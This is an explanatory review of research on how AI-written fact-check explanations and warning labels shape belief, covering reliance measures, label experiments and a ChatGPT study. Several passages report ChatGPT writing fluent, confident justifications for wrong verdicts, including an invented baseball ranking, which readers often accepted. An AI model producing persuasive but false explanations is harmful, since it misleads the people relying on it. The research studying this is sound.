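# How AI-Written Explanations of Fact-Check Verdicts Affect What People Believe

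## What a verdict explanation is and how its effect is measured

Fact-checking means working out whether a claim made in speech or writing is true. Journalists usually do it by hand, and a single claim can take several hours or days, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the automated process into stages: picking out claims worth checking, searching for evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give both the verdict and the justification in one short paragraph.

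A verdict is the judgement on a claim, such as true, false or unsure. A verdict explanation is the text that gives the reasons for the verdict. A bare flag is a verdict or warning label without reasons.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT, working from Wikipedia passages, returned the verdict "true". Its explanation was that Voyager 2 flew past on 25 August 1989, that no other craft has visited, and that Neptune has 14 known moons. The verdict is correct, and the facts in the explanation were correct as of 2023.

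The researchers then asked ChatGPT to explain why the same claim is false. It produced a paragraph as fluent as the first, with the same tone, the same Voyager date and the same appeal to Wikipedia. The paragraph cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had been to Neptune, and said that having 14 moons contradicts having "more than 13". Both steps are wrong, because a proposed mission is not a visit and 14 is more than 13.

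### What the sentences might do for a reader

Readers can learn facts from an explanation and use them to judge the claim. Someone who knew nothing about Neptune, for example, learns a date, a spacecraft and a count of moons.

An explanation can also help the reader decide whether to trust the verdict. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people check the answer. In their clearest example, an AI is asked whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze alone, but if it draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and notice if it runs through a wall. The bad Neptune paragraph can be checked too, since an attentive reader can see that 14 is more than 13. Readers can't check an explanation this way when it rests on facts they cannot look up.

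An explanation can also simply persuade, making the verdict more believable whether or not it is true. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes such explanations as "persuasive but not informative". The usual standards for a good justification don't rule them out. As Guo and colleagues point out, developers assess how readable and convincing a justification is and how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, and a justification for a wrong verdict can score well on all of these.

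To tell whether explanations help readers judge verdicts or only persuade them, experimenters can compare how readers respond to right and wrong verdicts. Explanations that only persuade lead readers to accept more of both, while explanations that help lead them to accept more right verdicts and fewer wrong ones. Most of the measures below are meant to capture this difference, but some fail to.

### The measures

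**Accuracy** is the share of claims that a reader judges correctly.

**Discernment** is the share of true items a person believes (or would share) minus the share of false items. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, explain why a study needs both kinds of item. Suppose a warning cuts belief in false headlines from 40% to 30%, and belief in true headlines from 70% to 60%. A study that showed only false headlines would count this as a success. But discernment is 30 points both before and after the warning, so people have become more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. Guay and colleagues recommend reporting the results for true and false items separately alongside discernment, because very different changes in belief can produce the same difference.

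Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, distinguish a person's ability to separate true from false from their general readiness to accept what they read, and either can change without the other. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object to the subtraction itself, because the result also depends on how readily a person calls something true. They prefer scores from signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people tell a signal from noise. One such score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Most experiments on AI fact-checks still report the simpler scores, so true and false items are worth examining separately wherever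 a study allows it.

**Belief change** is how much a fact-check shifts people's ratings of a claim. Researchers measure it by comparing each person's ratings before and after the fact-check, or by comparing people who saw it with people who did not. One version, the weight of advice, is the change in a reader's rating divided by the distance between their first rating and the AI's answer. If a reader puts a claim's chance of being true at 40%, sees the AI put it at 100%, and moves to 70%, the weight of advice is 0.5.

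**Reliance** is adopting the AI's verdict as one's own answer, whether or not it is right. Reliance is a behaviour, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, so it cannot be measured by people's attitudes towards the AI. **Overreliance** is adopting the verdict when it is wrong. **Appropriate reliance** is adopting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

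Counting how often a reader's answer matches the AI's can overstate reliance, because some readers would have given the same answer anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that the final answer follows the AI when the person and the AI disagree. To use a measure like this, researchers have to know what the reader thought before seeing the AI's answer. They can then also compute the two ratios used in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). Relative AI reliance is the share of readers who switched to the AI's answer, among those who started out wrong when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share who kept their own answer, among those who started out right when the AI was wrong.

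Fok and Weld reasonably object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows that AI has chosen sensibly, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore call reliance appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. That seems right as a standard for blaming readers, but the outcome still matters when judging an explanation, because a reader who sensibly follows a wrong AI still ends up believing something false.

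**Self-reported trust** is a rating, such as agreement with "I trust this system" on a five-point scale. It is a poor substitute for the behavioural measures. People who are short of time may follow an AI they distrust, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) notes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

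### How accuracy and overreliance can rise together

The table below uses invented numbers. Two groups each give 100 answers about the same claims. In each group, the AI's verdict is right for 80 answers and wrong for 20. One group sees only the verdict, while the other also reads an explanation.

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI is right (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
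| Correct answers when the AI is wrong (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct answers overall (of 100) | 72 | 78 |
| Overreliance: wrong verdicts adopted (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |

The explanation raises accuracy by six points but also raises overreliance from 40% to 70%. Researchers who reported only the third row would recommend the explanation without reservation.

A simple formula connects the rows. If p is the AI's own accuracy, then

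accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78 for the group with explanations and 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.72 for the other group. When readers can answer only "true" or "false", accuracy on wrong verdicts is 100% minus overreliance, so the second term in each sum captures the harm from overreliance. That term has a weight of only 0.2 because the AI is usually right. The results of Si and colleagues can be broken down in the same way.

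If the AI is less accurate, with p at 0.5, and everything else is unchanged, the explanation group scores 60% and the verdict-alone group 67.5%, so the same explanation now lowers accuracy. In this example, the explanation raises accuracy by 15 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 30 points when the AI is wrong, so it improves average accuracy only when p is above 2/3. The calculation assumes that readers behave the same however good the AI is, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on accurate automation and under-rely on unreliable automation.

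Discernment can also improve while overreliance gets worse, as it does in the table, where it rises from 44 to 56 points. If half the claims are true and half false, and readers answer only "true" or "false", discernment equals twice the accuracy minus one, so it rises whenever accuracy does.

Counting how often people follow the AI is not enough either. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right on seven and the person follows it on seven. If those are the same seven, the person gets everything right. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and rejects three of the right ones, accuracy drops to 40%. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad can even become more accurate by always following the AI. Following it on a random 70% of decisions gives an expected accuracy of 58%, while following it every time gives 70%. *On the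 Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, a conference paper from the same group, notes more generally that blindly following an AI can raise people's accuracy without making them any better at spotting its errors.

The same masking occurred in a real study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT's fact-checks of political headlines made no significant difference to average discernment, but belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 percentage points. ChatGPT was also unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines. The formula needs a separate term for "unsure" verdicts because they are neither right nor wrong.

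False trust and overreliance have different denominators, so they can differ widely for the same readers. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of the answers a reader accepted that were wrong. In the invented table, readers with explanations accepted 72 right verdicts and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Their false trust is 14 out of 86, or 16%, while their overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

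### What a study's design allows it to show

A control group that judges claims without help shows whether the AI fact-check as a whole makes people better or worse at judging them. To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict, a study needs a group that sees the verdict alone. Palod and colleagues included such a group in a study of answers to science and mathematics problems. Si and colleagues did not, so their comparison with unaided readers measures the combined effect of verdict and explanation.

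In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version, and researchers compare groups. Seeing one version can't influence a person's answers on another, but the groups have to be fairly large because people differ a good deal in knowledge and care. In a within-subjects design, each person sees several versions. This removes differences between people from the comparison, so fewer participants are needed, but someone already fooled by a wrong explanation may read the next one more warily.

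In many studies, people also answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this. Researchers can then see who switched answers, which they need to know for the finer measures of reliance. But people may stick to an answer they have already given, whereas someone scrolling past a fact-check has usually not committed to one. Studies that show the advice immediately are closer to ordinary reading, but researchers cannot tell from them who switched.

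Random assignment matters in any design. DeVerna and colleagues let some participants decide whether to open the AI's fact-check, and those who opened it believed more false headlines. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that opening the fact-check caused the difference, because people who choose to open it may differ from those who don't.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data. It stops researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting only the one that worked. Guay and colleagues want researchers to preregister value judgements too, such as whether believing a false item is worse than doubting a true one. DeVerna and colleagues preregistered their comparison of average discernment but not their breakdown by ChatGPT's correctness. The breakdown is the more interesting result, but it deserves somewhat less confidence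 because it was exploratory.

Researchers also have to decide how often the AI should be wrong. They can keep the errors a real system makes, which keeps the average realistic but leaves little data on overreliance. A reader who checks 20 claims with an AI that is right 78% of the time, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues, sees only four or five wrong verdicts. Palod and colleagues instead chose items so that the AI was wrong on four out of eight, because with a near-perfect AI even a reader who accepts everything looks well calibrated. They also recruited people with enough schooling to follow the explanations but not enough to solve the problems unaided. Such a study shows more clearly what happens when the AI is wrong, but its overall accuracy figure is a poor guide to accuracy with a fact-checker that errs on one claim in twenty. Estimating that accuracy requires putting the two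 conditional accuracies back into the formula with a realistic p.

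## Warning labels with and without an explanation

Social media platforms put warnings on false posts well before chatbots could write fact-checks, and researchers have tested those warnings on tens of thousands of people. Most of the tests compare a warning that has no explanation with no warning at all. Fewer compare warnings with and without an explanation, and in several of these the warning is presented as coming from an AI system.

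### What bare flags achieve

Warning labels work fairly well even without an explanation. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that labels reduce both belief in false posts and their spread. The size of the effect depends on the label's design and the content it is attached to.

In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants saw true and false news posts, either without warnings or with warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

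According to MIT Sloan, Martel and Rand see two possible explanations for why a warning label works even on people who distrust whoever issued it. The label may prompt people to look at the headline more critically, or people may avoid endorsing something labelled false because it could harm their reputation. Either could happen without the label giving any reasons, though in the second case the label would change what people are willing to say more than what they believe.

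In *Is Explanation the Cure?*, Hsu, Dai and colleagues (2023) conclude from earlier studies that a specific label such as "rated false" works better than a vague one such as "disputed". In an experiment reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, "false" labels lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.58 points on the rating scale and willingness to share them by 0.52.

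A warning label alone already produces much of the effect on belief, so adding an explanation is likely to make only a small further difference. A study needs a lot of participants to detect it.

### Notes that say why a post is misleading

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, compared bare flags to explanations in a preregistered experiment. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 real posts from X, half of them misleading, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw only the posts. Another also saw a bare flag on every misleading post, saying that expert fact-checkers had judged it misleading. A third saw the same kind of flag attributed to community fact-checkers.

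Instead of flags, the fourth group saw explanatory notes from Community Notes, the system on X in which contributors write notes that add context to posts. People rather than AI systems wrote the notes, and users with differing viewpoints had rated each one helpful. Participants rated how misleading each post was and how much they trusted the fact-check. In the table, both ratings range from 0 to 100, and the last three rows show changes compared with the group that saw no fact-checks.

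| | Expert flag | Community flag | Explanatory note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the fact-check | 59 | 57 | 63 |
| Misleading posts: rise in how misleading they seemed | 7.1 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Accurate posts: fall in how misleading they seemed | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Overall improvement in discernment | 6.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

People trusted the notes more than either flag, and the notes were better at helping them recognise misleading posts. But the flags were better at helping them recognise accurate posts, none of which had a label. People apparently took the missing flag as a sign that a post was accurate. Across both kinds of post, the notes lead the expert flags by only 0.3 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.334). An experiment with only misleading posts would have shown a clear advantage for explanations.

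(The overall figures are roughly the average of the two rows above them. Discernment as defined earlier, a difference between true and false items, would add the two changes together and come out about twice as large.)

The notes' advantage over expert flags depended on which political side a post favoured. For misleading posts that suited the reader's own politics, replacing an expert flag with a note raised the misleadingness rating by 2.4 points among Biden supporters and 4.5 among Trump supporters. For politically neutral posts, the gain was about 4.5 points in both groups. For posts that suited the other side, the replacement made no significant difference. Drolsbach and colleagues suggest that people already see such posts as clearly false and so need the explanation less.

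#### Context or authorship

Notes differ from expert flags in both author and content, so either could explain the extra trust in notes. People trusted the community flag slightly less than the expert flag, by 1.3 points, which suggests that the extra trust didn't come simply from trusting other users more than experts.

The flags, unlike the notes, also stated outright that the post had been judged misleading. Drolsbach and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 675 people, some of whom saw the notes with an explicit warning label added. The label made no difference to trust on average, but it improved discernment by about 1.7 points, perhaps because a note alone can leave readers feeling that the judgement is up to them.

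The researchers combined the two experiments to estimate the effect of adding an explanation to the same community flag. Trust rises by 5.4 points, misleading posts seem 5.5 points more misleading, and discernment improves by 2.5 points. Ratings of accurate posts hardly change. This is a fairer test of explanations than the comparison with expert flags because the warning itself stays the same, but the estimates are somewhat less certain because they combine results from separately recruited groups. The results suggest that a verdict with reasons works better than either one alone.

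The gain in trust did not appear among people who said they generally relied little on fact-checks. They trusted the notes about as much as the expert flags.

#### Other tests of reasons

In an online experiment, Mena (2025), in *Reducing Misinformation Credibility*, similarly found that explanations made warning labels more effective against misinformation that people find believable. They also made the labels seem more informative and helped people remember which fact-checking organisation the label came from. Drolsbach and colleagues likewise found no gain on posts that readers probably rejected already. Both results suggest that explanations help most when a reader might otherwise believe the claim.

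An earlier German project, *Countering Fake News* (Kirchner and Reuter, 2020), began with a survey of adults and a round of interviews about several possible measures, including warnings, related articles, shrinking the post and covering it up. People liked warnings and wanted platforms to explain why they had disputed a post. In the online experiment that followed, warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines, and warnings with an explanation had the strongest effect. Facebook's method at the time, which combined a smaller post with links to fact-checks, had no significant effect.

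Kirchner and Reuter judged effectiveness by how accurate people thought false headlines were. The results of Drolsbach and colleagues show that an advantage on false items can shrink or disappear once true items are also counted.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, describes an analysis of Twitter's warning labels by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman. Labels in general did not change how much people interacted with posts, but warnings that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction. That is encouraging, but if the posts Twitter chose for its fuller warnings were unlike the others, the posts themselves could account for some of the difference.

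### Explaining how the label was made

A platform can also explain where its labels come from. This process explanation doesn't depend on the particular claim, so the platform can use the same text for every label. It might be especially useful for labels from AI systems, which people may find hard to understand or trust.

*Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) was an early test of warning labels, and Seo (2023) gives the detailed results in *Empirical Studies on Platform-Driven and User-Initiated Methods for Misinformation Correction*. In the first experiment, 552 people judged political headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Some saw no warnings. Others saw each false headline with a warning that it was disputed by Snopes and PolitiFact, by a machine-learning algorithm, or by an algorithm "with 97% accuracy". Only the warning from human fact-checkers helped. People who saw it judged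 62% of headlines correctly, compared with 56% for people who saw no warning.

For the second experiment, with 624 people, the researchers removed the news sources from the headlines and replaced the accuracy figure with a bar chart. The chart scored each false story on the reliability of its source, the truthfulness of its content and the truthfulness of its pictures or video. This is closer to a process explanation than to a verdict explanation, because it shows which factors the algorithm used but gives no facts that contradict the story.

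People who saw the chart correctly identified 78.3% of the false headlines, while people who saw no warning identified 70.1%. The two groups judged real headlines about equally well (43.0% and 44.8% correct). The chart group had a higher sensitivity, a signal-detection score for how well people separate false from real news (1.41 compared with 1.20, p = 0.048).

This is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. People who saw the algorithm's warning without a chart identified 73.8% of the false headlines, which is between the other two figures. The reported tests compare each warning with no warning, so they don't establish that the chart was better than the plain warning, even though the chart group did significantly better than people without a warning and the plain-warning group did not. When people were shown new headlines without warnings a little later, those who had seen the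 chart also did no better than anyone else.

Only 12% of people who saw the chart said they trusted the warning a lot or a great deal, compared with 31% for the fact-checkers' warning. But the fact-checkers' warning no longer improved people's judgements once the news sources were removed.

#### A written process explanation

Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, tested a written process explanation. They asked 1,473 Americans to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines, half of which were false. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw labels on the false headlines, supposedly from a system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary people. A third group saw the same labels, each with an identical description of how the system worked.

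In the control group, people rated true headlines 0.267 points higher than false ones on average. The study uses this gap to measure sharing discernment. The labels alone widened it by 0.135 points, and the labels with the process explanation widened it by 0.217. Both increases were significant, but the difference between them was not (p = 0.110).

The p-value here comes from a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different effect sizes are given the data. It is the share of the model's estimates in which the explanation added nothing or did harm. The estimated chance that the explanation helped is therefore about 89%, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard. Epstein and colleagues say a firm answer would need a larger study.

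Two things about the study may have hidden part of any real effect. Before rating headlines, the group with plain labels also read a statement about how the system worked, so they weren't entirely without a process explanation. Many people also didn't notice which version they had seen. Those who saw plain labels were more likely to report seeing labels with an explanation than labels without one.

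The explanation did not increase trust in the system (p = 0.33), so if it improved people's sharing decisions, it probably did so in some other way. Epstein and colleagues found weak evidence that people considered the explained labels more informative, and some evidence that the explanation helped older, less educated and more conservative participants more than others.

#### When an explanation makes people doubt everything

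Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the bar charts again in *Reliability Matters* and got less encouraging results. Their three experiments on COVID-19 news had 2,692 participants in total, all of whom saw an AI system's warning on the false stories. Unlike the 2019 experiments, these therefore directly compare warnings with and without a chart.

In the first experiment, the chart rated the credibility of each false story's content, source and reader comments. People who saw it rated the news as a whole less accurate than people who saw only the warning (4.47 versus 4.67 on a seven-point scale). The drop was significant for real stories but not for false ones. Seo interprets this as greater caution overall. People who saw the chart showed no sign of having become better at telling real stories from false ones.

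The second experiment added a version of the chart with red bars that rated how false each story was. This version did lower belief in the false stories, from 3.17 with the warning alone to 2.89. But belief in the real stories also fell slightly, from 5.48 to 5.33, and the difference between the two drops was not significant. Trust in the AI system was 5.49 among people who saw no chart, 5.18 with the credibility chart and 4.98 with the red one.

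The charts may be part of the problem. The researchers gave every false story two low scores and one high one. In the credibility chart, this meant that a warning that the story was false appeared next to a bar showing, say, that its source was highly credible. The red chart used the same scores for falsity, so two of its three bars suggested that the story was not very false. The red chart still reduced belief, which suggests that people were reacting more to the colour and the word "false" than to the scores.

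Seo and colleagues think people became suspicious of real stories because they worried the AI had missed some false ones. The third experiment supports this. When the researchers described the system as reliable, ratings of real stories rose from 5.35 to 5.68, while ratings of false stories barely changed. Telling readers how often the system makes mistakes may therefore be more useful than showing them a chart of the factors behind each label.

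### Evidence that reasons add little

The experiment by Hsu and colleagues is the closest to an AI fact-check, because a language model wrote the explanations. They took 24 political claims, half of them false, from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They gave GPT-4 the fact-checkers' evidence on the false ones, and it wrote one sentence for each false claim in the form "If we were to say … instead of … the claim would be correct". The researchers checked every sentence for errors.

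Each participant judged eight claims, four false and four real. They then read the claims again, either with no help or with a warning tag or GPT-4's explanations on the false ones. They judged the claims again afterwards, and once more a day or two later. The table shows the share of correct answers from the 215 people in the analysis.

| | Before | Soon after | A day or two later |
|---|---|---|---|
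| False claims, with explanation | 41% | 77% | 69% |
| False claims, with warning tag | 40% | 72% | 66% |
| False claims, no help | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| Real claims, explanation group | 35% | 44% | 40% |
| Real claims, warning-tag group | 33% | 52% | 49% |
| Real claims, no help | 35% | 37% | 34% |

Warning labels worked both with and without an explanation, and for false claims their effects did not differ significantly, either soon afterwards (p = 0.65) or later (p = 0.99). The researchers had expected the effects of explanations to last longer because explanations give people more to remember.

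Accuracy on real claims, which had neither tags nor explanations, rose by 19 percentage points in the warning-tag group and by 9 in the explanation group. Drolsbach and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Across all eight claims, people who saw the tag got about 62% right soon afterwards, and people who saw explanations got about 60.5%. In both studies, explanations did a little better on false items and warnings alone did better on unlabelled true ones, so overall results were similar.

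However, the null result is not strong evidence that the two work equally well. With about 70 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an advantage of a few points. The design may also have made the explanations less effective. They appeared beside the same red stop sign as the warning, and Hsu and colleagues suspect that people reacted to the sign without reading the small text next to it. The explanations were also fairly thin, since each was a single sentence correcting one detail.

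#### How much detail a correction needs

Research on corrections in general is divided on whether more detailed explanations work better. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues in which detailed debunking messages worked better than less detailed ones. The proposed reason is that people need an alternative account to replace the false one. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) recommended the simplest message that provides such an account. But Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) found that the style of a correction, including whether its explanation was simple or deep, made very little difference.

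These findings are compatible if a correction needs some explanation but gains little from more. On that view, adding one good reason to a "false" label might help, but adding three more would not. The small gains from Community Notes fit this view, though the result from Hsu and colleagues gives it little support.

One argument for detailed explanations is that people who remember why a claim is false will go on rejecting it. *Combatting rumors around the French election* tested this idea with fact-checking articles. In all four of its studies, people who remembered more of the article were more likely to reject the rumour. But that could be because attentive people both remember more and judge better. In one study, the researchers therefore gave some participants a memory test right after they read the article, which helped them remember it a week later. These participants believed the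 rumours no less than the others did. So an explanation's effect may not last longer just because people remember its details.

### Labels that are wrong and labels that are missing

In nearly all of these comparisons, the researchers labelled only false items, and the labels were always right. Drolsbach and colleagues put a flag or note on every misleading post and no accurate ones. Epstein and colleagues simulated a system with perfect accuracy, and Hsu and colleagues used PolitiFact's verdicts and explanations they had checked by hand. In the formula given earlier, p was 1, so overreliance was impossible.

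Epstein and colleagues point out about their own experiment that when every label is right, anything that makes people follow labels more often also improves their judgement. The gains in these studies therefore cannot show whether explanations help people check a claim or only persuade them.

#### Wrong labels

A warning lowers belief in whatever it is attached to. When the information is accurate, psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* summarises research by Hameleers and Marquart, who found that maliciously attached labels can make authentic content less credible. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's mistakes also made true headlines less credible.

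A warning can reduce belief in true items it isn't attached to. Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misinformation made people more doubtful of both true and false news. Hameleers and van der Meer, in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, raise the same concern about media literacy messages, which teach people to look out for false information. The charts in *Reliability Matters* may have had a similar effect, since they reduced belief in real stories that had no label.

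#### Missing labels

People can also draw conclusions from the absence of a label. A headline may have no warning because nobody has checked it, or because a fact-checker found it to be true. If readers assume it has passed a check, warnings on some false headlines will make false headlines without warnings more believable, which is known as the implied truth effect.

The inference is often reasonable. Suppose that a reader thinks half of all headlines are false and that the platform labels 60% of the false ones. Out of 100 headlines, 50 are true and 50 are false, and 30 of the false ones have labels. That leaves 70 without labels, of which 50 are true. The reader should now give an unlabelled headline a 71% chance of being true, up from 50%. This is right on average, but the 20 false headlines that the platform missed get the same boost. More generally, if t is the share of headlines that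 are true and c is the share of false ones with labels, then

chance that an unlabelled headline is true = t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − c)).

The more complete people believe the labelling to be, the more they will believe whatever it misses.

Pennycook, Rand and colleagues tested whether putting warnings on some false headlines affects belief in false headlines without warnings. According to Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire*, 5,271 people rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Control groups saw no warnings, while other groups saw warnings on six of the false headlines. The warnings reduced belief in the headlines that had them but increased belief in the other false headlines. The systematic review *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* quotes the researchers as warning that labels on "blatantly false content" may make subtler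 misinformation seem more accurate.

The experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues contained no unlabelled misleading posts, so inferring that an unlabelled post was accurate could only help participants. The results still allow a rough estimate for a platform that misses many false posts. If a missing label made misleading posts seem more accurate by the same amount as it did accurate posts (5.2 points with expert flags and 3.2 with notes), expert flags would have to cover more than about 42% of misleading posts to reduce average belief in them, and notes more than 25%.

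Both thresholds are probably too high, because people should infer less from a missing label when labels are rare. But the comparison suggests that explanations have an advantage the original experiment could not show. They appear to increase belief in unlabelled posts less than bare flags do, which matters most where many false posts have no label.

One remedy is to label true items as well. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, a study of fact-checks about the Olympics, notes that Pennycook and colleagues countered the implied truth effect by tagging true headlines as "verified". Human fact-checkers can label only a fraction of what people post. An AI fact-checker can give a verdict on every claim a reader asks about, so fewer claims go unlabeled. But because it judges far more claims, it will also give more wrong verdicts, with explanations as fluent as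 those for the right ones.

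## Readers' accuracy when the AI explanation is right and when it is wrong

Si and colleagues tested how readers cope with an AI fact-checker that is sometimes wrong, in a study released in 2023 and published in 2024. They recruited 80 people online and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half true and half false.

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset in which crowdworkers had written claims based on Wikipedia with the aim of fooling other people who had to check them. The researchers sampled 200, choosing only claims that take at least two separate Wikipedia sentences to verify. They told participants not to search the web. The groups differed in what they saw next to each claim:

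- **No help:** nothing but the claim.
- **Passages:** the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system found on Wikipedia.
- **Explanation:** a short paragraph by ChatGPT, giving a verdict and the reasons for it.
- **Two-sided explanation:** one ChatGPT paragraph arguing that the claim is true and another arguing that it is false.
- **Passages and explanation:** the ten paragraphs together with the single explanation, which cited them.

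ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) worked from the same ten paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without them. The search system found all the necessary sentences for 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those claims but only 67.6% of the rest, and participants in all four groups with help also did worse on the rest.

People without help judged 59% of claims correctly, people with passages 73%, and people with explanations 74%. Reading the passages took 2.53 minutes per claim, and reading the explanations took 1.01 minutes. At that pace, someone with explanations can check about 59 claims in an hour and get 44 right, while someone with passages can check about 24 and get 17 right.

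### Splitting the results

The results change when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict. The table shows the share of correct answers in each group. The overall figures for the last two groups are estimates from the formula given earlier.

| | Overall | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
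| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation adopted its verdict 65% of the time, so they were less accurate than if they had guessed at random. People who judged the same claims without help gave the same wrong answer 51% of the time.

Readers accepted 87% of the right verdicts, so they weren't completely uncritical. Compared with no help, explanations raised agreement with right verdicts by 26 points and with wrong ones by 14. An explanation that only persuaded people should raise both by similar amounts, so readers seem to have got some information as well. Passages did better by this measure. People who read them without seeing ChatGPT's verdicts agreed with the right ones 18 points more often than people without help, and with the wrong ones 5 points less often.

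Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted most explanations without trying to tell good ones from bad. In the explanation group, slower participants tended to be less accurate (r = −0.54), though that group had only 16 people.

#### Arguments on both sides

Two-sided explanations removed the harm caused by wrong explanations, but also much of the benefit of right ones. Compared with a single explanation, they raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when that explanation was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. Both changes were significant.

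One false claim shows why people struggled. It said that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees to four World Series championships and ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. Those wins put him fifth. ChatGPT's paragraph against the claim gave the correct rank. Its paragraph in favour cited Wikipedia, repeated the number of wins and said that Torre ranks third. A baseball fan might know which rank was invented, but anyone else had no way of checking the two equally confident paragraphs, and some participants chose the wrong one.

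In 41.8% of the reasons participants gave for their judgements, they compared the two arguments and chose the more convincing one. In another 26.9%, they adopted the answer that both arguments supported. ChatGPT sometimes wrote that a claim was true even when asked to argue that it was false, which was a useful clue.

#### Passages alongside the explanation

People who had both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read more than the explanation. But when the explanation was wrong, they got only 43% right. That was eight points better than with the explanation alone, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The paper's introduction nevertheless calls the reduction in overreliance significant.

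When the explanation is wrong, readers who see it alongside the passages are 11 points less accurate than those who see the passages alone. With 16 people per group, this gap could be due to chance. If it is real, a wrong explanation can lead people away from the correct answer even when the evidence is on the same screen.

### How readers caught the errors

When people in the explanation group rejected a wrong verdict, they most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). One true claim stated, in jokey language, that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false but explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation sounded "like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

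A reader can catch this without knowing anything about Hughes. The false paragraph about Torre does not contradict itself, so a reader has to know the facts or look them up. People who also had the passages could look them up there, and they relied on the passages in 63.5% of the cases where they corrected ChatGPT and on self-contradiction in only 15.9%.

People also rejected explanations that gave the right verdict, most often because they relied on personal knowledge or guessed (46.4% of these cases in the explanation group). One person accepted a false claim about a music room in Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour. In another 25% of these cases, the explanation's reasoning was wrong or poor.

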